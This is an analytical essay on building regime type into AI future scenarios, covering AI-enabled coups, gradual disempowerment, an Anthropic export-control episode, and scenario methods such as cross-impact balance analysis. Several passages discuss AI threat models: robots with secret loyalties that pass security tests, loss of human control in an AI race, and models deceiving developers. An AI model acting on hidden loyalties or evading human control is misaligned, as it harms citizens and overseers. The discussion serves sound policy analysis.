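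A democracy could be vulnerable too. Losing an election removes a leader only if soldiers and officials then obey the winner.

Three arguments from 2025 apply this reasoning to AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the research organisation Forethought, covers the fastest route and argues that AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, or the head of an AI project could build military robots with secret loyalties that security tests fail to detect.

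A slower route resembles the politics of oil states, whose rulers depend little on taxpayers. Some writers call the equivalent danger from AI the "intelligence curse". Governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have less reason to educate people, employ them or keep them healthy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from rulers to society. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose influence over all three, even if nobody plans a coup and no single breakthrough occurs. Losing influence over one can also weaken people's influence over the others. For example, a company that no longer needs many employees can still spend its profits on lobbying for lower taxes.

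The record of oil states suggests that none of this is inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make countries less democratic in data going back to 1800. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did hinder democracy from about 1980, after governments had taken over profits that used to go to foreign companies. If they are right, it matters who receives the income from AI. A government that still has to tax private companies and their staff depends on more people than one that owns the AI.

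*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. These scenarios assume that technology keeps advancing as humans lose power, but progress may not continue through the disruption. Chip factories need electricity, spare parts and public order, all of which mass unemployment or political collapse could interrupt. The objection is strongest while people still run the factories and power stations, and weaker if AI can run them.

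### Companies hold the systems

The National Intelligence Council noted in 2021 that large technology companies had resources and influence rivaling those of some states, and that their interests could conflict with those of governments. However, no company has a central role in any of its five scenarios. As of 2026, companies rather than governments have built the leading AI systems, so a scenario needs to explain how far a government can control those companies.

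Regime type is a poor guide to where these scenarios fail. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter issued under the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the letter told the company to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not filter users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's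 return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

A democratic government withdrew two of the world's most capable AI models with one letter. China's government generally has far more power over its companies, but many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which neither Beijing nor the developer can recall once people abroad have downloaded them. How much a state controls AI therefore depends partly on whether the model runs on a company's own servers.

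The order also did not distinguish between the usual blocs. It excluded foreigners by nationality, so on paper it treated a Dane and a Saudi alike, although Denmark is a liberal democracy and a US ally. A government that regards its best AI as a security asset may hesitate to share it even with its closest partners, which would undermine the cooperation in *Renaissance of Democracies*.

Regime type does help explain what happened next. Within three days, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, publicly discussed the law behind the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jack Ma had much less chance to contest his treatment in China.

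But critics can contest only the controls they know about. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had still not published. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether companies could share their models with foreign governments. Cody instead concludes from the July reversal that such controls are hard to sustain while customers can get comparable AI elsewhere. This competition would limit an autocracy's power as well.

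### Democracy and autocracy may themselves change

Researchers have previously revised what counts as a democracy. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, yet Polity gives Switzerland its top score from 1848 onwards, because its coders do not consider how many people can vote. V-Dem includes the right to vote. AI could create a similar problem of definition for a scenario that runs to 2045.

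AI could separate features of government that usually go together. Suppose a country has free elections, secret ballots, opposition parties that campaign, and open courts, but most voters get their political information from two AI systems, and the ruling party secretly influences the instructions of both. Experts might give the country a high democracy score for years because they cannot see the instructions.

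AI could make an autocracy more responsive to its citizens. Dictators often lack honest information because people are afraid to complain and officials hide bad news. A government that analysed millions of the conversations people have with AI could find out what they want without letting them vote. It might fix potholes and shorten hospital queues faster than some elected governments, but its citizens would still have no way to remove it.

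None of the measures described earlier would directly record the replacement of human officials with AI systems. In a democracy, an official can refuse an illegal order to destroy ballots or arrest a judge. If AI systems replace those officials and obey whoever gives the orders, the government could become much easier to overthrow while the constitution and the country's score stay the same. However, an AI built to refuse illegal orders could be harder to bribe or threaten than a human official.

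Democracy is still a useful concept after these examples, because future rulers will still have some way of gaining, keeping and losing power, but the examples are a reason to measure it differently. In the first, voters have partly lost the ability to remove the ruling party, and in the second they never had it. A broad definition of regime type fits both cases better than a checklist of elections and parties.

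### Neither government may be in control

The National Intelligence Council's three rivalry scenarios leave out the possibility that both sides lose control of the technology they compete over. The Council lists "runaway AI" in its technology chapter as a low-probability, high-impact risk, alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. But it never connects this risk with the rivalry, even though a race gives each side a reason to skip safety tests.

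Humans could lose control suddenly, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where elections in the United States and party rule in China make no difference to the result. They could also lose it over decades, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, while both governments appear to function normally. A minister might sign decisions that AI systems have drafted, checked and recommended, in an economy too complicated for any person to understand. Whether that minister was elected or appointed by a party committee would explain little about the decisions.

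Ministries can still plan for a future without human control, because in the years beforehand governments can require tests, slow development or negotiate with one another. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to ensure that an AI capable of replacing their researchers would pursue the goals they intend. They also think China could probably steal the method for training it. If both judgements are right, a democratic lead would offer little protection, because the leading country might not control its own AI and its rival could soon have a copy.

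Regime type could still affect how likely this outcome is, because employees who can speak to journalists might expose a dangerous system earlier than employees who fear arrest. But a public warning does not guarantee a good response, as the two endings of *AI 2027* illustrate.

### The democratic renaissance, with advanced AI

The six links in *Renaissance of Democracies* provide a concrete test. Suppose the scenario begins as the National Intelligence Council describes it, but AI replaces most skilled labour within a few years.

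| Link in the original scenario | With advanced AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Research bodies and companies in OECD countries share more | Weakens | A few companies guard the most valuable knowledge, and governments may restrict access |
| Research produces major advances | Holds, but with a different cause | Computing capacity matters more than the number of scientists |
| The advances set off an economic boom | Holds for output, may reverse for wages | Income moves from workers to the owners of AI |
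| Richer governments provide better services | Holds if they can tax the new income | Payroll taxes now provide about a third of US federal revenue, the corporate income tax about a tenth |
| Governments become more transparent and trust recovers | May reverse | People lose their jobs, and rulers depend on them less |
| Developing countries adopt democracy | Weakens | Success appears to come from chips, not from elections |

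Numbers make the middle links easier to judge. Suppose output doubles while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 25 percent, and the government taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 10 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 |
| Profits | 40 | 150 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 15 |
| Tax on profits | 4 | 15 |
| Total tax | 22 | 30 |

Workers' total take-home income falls by 7, from 42 to 35. The government collects 8 more without raising any tax rate, so it could compensate them in full. Whether it would is a political question, which the Council did not have to consider in the original scenario because it assumed that the boom raised people's incomes. An elected government has a strong reason to pay because it needs votes. But half of its revenue now comes from profits, up from less than a fifth, so a threat by the owners of AI to move abroad would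 have more influence on it.

If AI can do the work, some of the autocracies' weaknesses also matter less, including China's ageing population, Russia's stagnating workforce and the loss of scientists to other countries. China's main obstacle would then be a shortage of chips. Japan and Germany would benefit too, if they could buy or build enough AI.

In the original scenario, new technology improves education and job skills in developing countries faster than expected. Those skills would bring in less income if AI could do the same work. India, one of the four countries that embrace democracy in the scenario, earns much of its export income from software and office services, which AI can do more easily than farming or construction. Its government might still admire American institutions, but it would probably pay more attention to who supplies its AI and whether that supplier could cut it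 off.

### Institutions may set the pace

The rerun assumes that AI replaces most skilled labour within a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan reject that assumption in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will limit its effects on society.

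Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. An AI that cut discovery to one month would reduce the total from twelve years to just over eight, because patients in a trial would still have to take the drug and doctors would still have to wait for the results. Even instant discovery would save only a third of the time. Kapoor and colleagues treat such bottlenecks as the start of the analysis, so they also ask whether regulators could make testing faster.

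In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as an example of a technology that was both transformative and "normal". They do not use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half by 1920. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory.

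Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can soon automate AI research. They see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Like the test by Owen and Bye, this is good evidence about AI in 2026 but weaker evidence about 2028, because the dispute is over how fast such results will improve.

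If they are right, the older scenarios keep much of their value. Governments would have ten or twenty years to retrain workers, change taxes and reform hospitals, and voters could replace those that failed. Rulers would still depend on workers and soldiers for most of that time. The Council's central question, whether governments can meet public demands, would remain the right one for 2040. Even "human-machine teaming" would describe most jobs reasonably well.

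This view also gives regime type a role it doesn't have in scenarios that ignore the technology. Courts, professional bodies, trade unions and local voters can slow AI adoption, and they are usually more independent in democracies. Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A democracy might therefore adopt useful AI more slowly than an autocracy that can overrule objections, but it might also avoid more of the disasters that follow when nobody is allowed to object.

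But the argument about bottlenecks is stronger for some uses of AI than for others. It is convincing for medicine, construction and law, where safety rules or physical work take time. It is less convincing inside an AI company, which can use its own models for research without asking a regulator or persuading a customer. It is also weak for an autocrat's police, who don't have to wait for safety trials and, in China, have bought more facial recognition within months of local unrest. A scenario could reasonably show hospitals and schools changing slowly while AI research and surveillance change within months. People could then lose political power long before they lose their jobs.

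## How can regime type be built into an AI scenario set?

Scenario authors can avoid most of these mistakes by splitting regime type into parts, checking which parts fit with which kinds of AI progress, and leaving regime type out when it would not change anyone's decision. *Renaissance of Democracies* describes politics in detail and technology vaguely, while many AI scenarios do the reverse. *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) argues for combining the two kinds of scenario. It uses the history of atomic technology to show that an invention's effects depend heavily on when and where it appears.

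### Four variables instead of two boxes

Four features of a country matter most for decisions about AI.

| Variable | Possible values | A decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the executive | Strong, weak, none | Can a court stop a president from replacing officials with AI? |
| Free flow of information | Open, partly controlled, controlled | Can an engineer reveal that a model deceives its developers? |
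| Rules of succession | Competitive elections, another agreed rule, no agreed rule | Does a leader who controls powerful AI ever have to leave? |
| State control over AI developers | Through published laws, by emergency order, by direct command | Who can order a company to withdraw a model? |

The first three are parts of regime type, but state control over developers is separate because it concerns a government's power over companies rather than how rulers hold office. It belongs in the table because authors otherwise tend to guess it from regime type. The American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models showed that such guesses are unreliable.

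Splitting regime type into separate features also captures changes that a label of "democracy" or "autocracy" misses, such as weaker legislative limits on the American president or the end of the presidential term limit in China. V-Dem scores several of these features separately, so scenario writers don't have to invent the starting values.

### Listing the combinations

Morphological analysis lists every combination of values and removes the contradictory ones. Authors usually check values in pairs, since ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. The check can be a yes or no, or a grade. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a set of scenarios for a thousand years from now, graded each pair's consistency from 0 to 3 and kept only the pairs that scored 2 or 3.

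A small example needs three variables, which describe the country with the leading AI developers:

- **Government:** accountable, if voters, courts or a legislature can stop or remove its leaders, or unaccountable.
- **AI progress:** rapid, if AI takes over most AI research within five years, or gradual.
- **Control of the most capable AI:** the state, a few firms, or many actors.

That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations.

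| Government and progress | State | A few firms | Many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable, gradual | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Accountable, rapid | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Unaccountable, gradual | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Unaccountable, rapid | Keep | Keep | Drop |

The two dropped combinations pair rapid progress with control by many actors. Dropping them assumes that the leading systems need more computing capacity than most organisations can afford, and that nobody else can copy them quickly. The second half is doubtful, because open-weight models were only about four months behind closed ones in early 2026. Four months could still be a large lead if AI were doing the research. An author should write the assumption next to the gap in the table, so that a reader who rejects it can put the two combinations back.

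Two other cuts are harder to defend. One would drop scenarios that combine accountable government with state control. But the United States built the atomic bomb in a government programme and held a presidential election during it, so democracies don't always leave technology to private companies. The other would drop scenarios that combine unaccountable government with rapid progress and a few firms. A dictator might seize any company with such powerful AI, but the company might seize the government first, and this cut would remove the coup that Forethought warned about.

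Ten combinations are still a lot to read. If progress is gradual, voters and rulers have time to respond, so who controls AI at the start may matter less. An author who accepts this could merge the six gradual combinations into two, one for each kind of government, leaving six scenarios.

Published exclusions can also hide an assumption. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else, with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless a multilateral agreement coordinates development. These two conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both can be true if it is Chinese, so the exclusion seems to assume an American front-runner. The Centre also says it left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, not because a safe outcome is unlikely.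 But the pairing it lists as excluded is open-weight models with *inadequate* guardrails, which looks like the wrong way round. Readers can find such problems only because the Centre published its reasons, which few scenario authors do.

### Why independence matters

An author who treats two variables as independent can misjudge how likely they are to occur together. Suppose democratic backsliding has a probability of 0.2 and rapid AI progress has a probability of 0.5. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. But if backsliding has a probability of 0.35 under rapid progress and 0.05 otherwise, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175, even though the overall probability of each is unchanged.

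| | With rapid progress | With gradual progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding, if independent | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Backsliding, if linked | 0.175 | 0.025 | 0.20 |

Half of all backsliding happens alongside rapid AI progress in the first row, and seven eighths does in the second. Given the second row, a foreign ministry planning for an ally's democratic decline would need a plan that also works when AI is changing very fast, and could almost ignore slower progress.

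The numbers do not show why rapid AI progress and democratic backsliding are linked. Rapid progress might weaken democracy, for instance by making officials easier to replace. Or the same president might weaken the courts and remove the rules that slow AI companies down. Slowing AI would reduce backsliding in the first case but not necessarily in the second.

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), the largest published morphological analysis of AI futures in this literature, has this problem. It uses 14 variables with three or four values each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The three researchers, who worked at the US National Intelligence University, received 79 surveys rating how likely each value was and 42 rating its impact on security and stability. They told respondents to judge each value independently, averaged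 the ratings for each pair of values, and used an algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups, which became four scenarios.

Averaging the likelihoods of two values does not show whether the values belong together. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 0.67, international cooperation 0.37 and strong international governance 0.43. Strong governance and an arms race therefore average 0.55, while strong governance and cooperation average only 0.40, although strong governance surely fits better with cooperation. An average can also be higher than the combination's maximum possible probability. For the invented numbers above, the average would be 0.35, but the combination cannot be more likely than backsliding itself, which has an overall probability of 0.2. Kilian and colleagues separately studied links between variables through correlations between ratings, but two ratings can rise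 together because the same people worry about both.

The four scenarios therefore range from mild to alarming. In the worst, *Emergence*, AI improves suddenly in a non-Western country during an arms race, while companies or secret government programmes keep the technology to themselves. These values all have high impact scores, so the method would tend to group them even if none of them made the others more likely.

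The region where advanced AI first appears may be a proxy for regime type, which is not one of the 14 variables. Respondents rated the impact at 0.20 for the United States and Europe and 0.66 for the Asia-Pacific. Presumably many were thinking of China, but the Asia-Pacific also includes Japan and South Korea. If respondents were worried about one-party rule, or about a rival of the United States, the survey should have asked about that directly.

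### Scoring how the values affect each other

Cross-impact balance analysis deals with links between variables directly. Instead of asking whether two values can coexist, it asks whether each one favours or hinders the other. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes how it works. Experts score the direct effect of each value on every value of the other variables, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly favours). For any combination, the analyst then adds up the scores that each value receives from the rest. A combination is consistent if, for every variable,

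total score of the chosen value ≥ total score of each alternative.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who may agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Ray influences Helen, Tom thinks highly of Helen, and Ray likes to contradict Max. Only two combinations are consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and the other three disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both. Neither influences the other directly, but Ray influences Tom through Helen, which checking each pair separately would miss.

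The table below applies the method to the 12 combinations, using invented scores. Each row shows how one value affects the others. The scores within each group add up to zero, as Weimer-Jehle recommends, because anything that favours one value should hinder its alternatives.

| Effect of ↓ on → | Accountable / unaccountable | Gradual / rapid | State / few firms / many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable | – | +1 / −1 | −2 / +1 / +1 |
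| Unaccountable | – | 0 / 0 | +2 / −1 / −1 |
| Gradual | 0 / 0 | – | −1 / 0 / +1 |
| Rapid | −1 / +1 | – | +1 / +1 / −2 |
| State control | −2 / +2 | −1 / +1 | – |
| A few firms | 0 / 0 | −2 / +2 | – |
| Many actors | +2 / −2 | +2 / −2 | – |

Consider an accountable government, rapid progress and control by a few firms, which is roughly where the United States may be heading:

1. **Control:** a few firms score 1 + 1 = 2, while the state and many actors each score −1. This passes.
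2. **Progress:** rapid scores −1 + 2 = 1 and gradual scores −1. This passes.
3. **Government:** accountable scores −1 + 0 = −1 and unaccountable scores +1. This fails.

The analyst can then change the failing value and check again. With an unaccountable government, state control of AI scores higher than control by a few firms. Changing that value to state control makes the combination consistent. On these scores, a democracy with rapid AI progress would drift into a dictatorship that controls its own AI.

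Only two of the 12 combinations are consistent. One has an accountable government, gradual progress and many actors, and the other has an unaccountable government, rapid progress and state control. Keeping only these two would again leave one good democratic future and one bad autocratic one.

A small change of opinion can also change the result. If rapid progress is judged to have no effect on accountability, −1 / +1 becomes 0 / 0, and the combination that failed now ties on government and passes. This adds a third, far more reassuring future. Cross-impact scores are therefore better for finding which opinions a scenario depends on than for deciding which scenarios to delete.

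### A model that includes regime type

Most work with cross-impact balance analysis concerns energy, climate and sustainability, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* of ZIRIUS, the University of Stuttgart centre that developed the method. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) is a recent exception that comes close to what an AI scenario author would need. It models the world in 2040 and was produced for the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. Its 11 variables include "polity type" and the rollout of information technology, though not AI by name. The team made over 1,800 judgements about how the variables' values affect each other. Of 4.05 million combinations of values, 11 were consistent.

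Polity type has five values, and they appear very unevenly among the 11 results:

| Polity type | Consistent futures | Rollout of information technology |
|---|---|---|
| Illiberal democracy | 8 | Unmanaged in 4, limited in 3, managed in 1 |
| Strong autocracy | 1 | Managed |
| Strong democracy | 1 | Managed |
| No central state | 1 | Limited |
| Weak autocracy | 0 | – |

A separate value for countries without a central state improves on the Polity scale, which puts some collapsed states in the middle. But strong and weak autocracy differ in state capacity as well as regime type. The model also has a single polity type for the whole world, so it cannot represent a democratic United States competing with an autocratic China. An AI scenario set would need a separate regime variable for each of the two countries.

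The one future with strong democracy is also the only good one, with low violence, low inequality and better technology. *Mapping Pathways Through the Polycrisis* (2025) describes a webinar in which Homer-Dixon concluded that without democracy "there appears no way there". The team's own scores for the effects of democracy helped to produce this finding, so it is weaker than it sounds. It would be more convincing if the good future still appeared when other people, including some who doubt the benefits of democracy, filled in the scores. Homer-Dixon and colleagues plan to publish the matrix so that anyone can try this, and they acknowledge that their values inevitably influence their judgements.

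Their claims about probability need more caution. They call the consistent futures the world's most probable ones and report how many of the other combinations eventually lead to each. Over three million lead to some form of illiberal decline and about ten thousand to the good future. These counts can't be read as odds, because the world starts from one particular combination rather than a random one. The counts can also change with the rule for changing failing values, as Weimer-Jehle points out, although the consistent combinations stay the same. The account of the webinar gives about 100,000 for the good future, ten times the figure in the August report, and does not explain the difference.

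### What the extra variables cost

The number of judgements grows quickly as variables are added. The example above has 12 combinations and 16 pairs of values to check. Replacing "accountable or unaccountable" with three variables (limits on the executive, flow of information and rules of succession), each with three values, gives 162 combinations and 78 pairs. Cross-impact scoring needs two judgements per pair, one in each direction, so the total rises from 32 to 156. Giving China its own set of variables would add many more. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other dangerous industries, calls cross-impact analysis very complex and suggests that AI companies use it for particularly important decisions.

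*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) replaces the usual workshop with simulated experts and adds random shocks to see which scenarios survive. This makes the exercise easy to repeat with different scores. However, a hundred simulated experts built on one model may share its mistakes about politics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people.

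More variables also make the results harder to explain. A minister can remember four futures from a two-axis grid, but not 162 combinations or the reasons for rejecting most of them. The Centre for Future Generations cut 25 candidate variables to nine, and introduces its scenarios with a simple map of only two. That seems a sensible compromise, as long as the full list is available to anyone who wants to challenge it.

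The most serious drawback is that nobody can check most of the judgements. There is no record of how rapid AI progress affects courts, so a score of −1 is an opinion that looks like a measurement. Checking factors in pairs also does not guarantee that the whole scenario is believable. Sceptics of AI scenarios make a similar complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), that plausible steps can add up to an implausible story. For example, accountable government can coexist with state control of AI, and with rapid progress, but it is much less certain to survive both at once, as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* illustrates.

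Because of these costs, authors should include regime type only if it could change what their readers do. They can test this by writing down the best decision under each value of the variable. An electricity company planning a power line to a new data centre needs to know how much computing capacity its customers will want. If it would build the same line whether or not the country's courts stay independent, including regime type would lengthen the scenarios without helping the company decide. But a European health ministry choosing an American AI supplier for the next fifteen years needs to know whether a president could cut off its access overnight, and whether a court or Congress could reverse the order. The ministry therefore needs scenarios that vary the limits on the executive, and can leave out the other two parts of regime type.

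The test is harder to apply when the authors don't know who will use their scenarios. The Government Office for Science wants its AI scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across the British government, where some departments buy software and others manage alliances. Such a set could leave regime type out of its main scenarios. Departments that need it could get a variant of one or two of them in which a major ally's courts and legislature lose their power over the executive.
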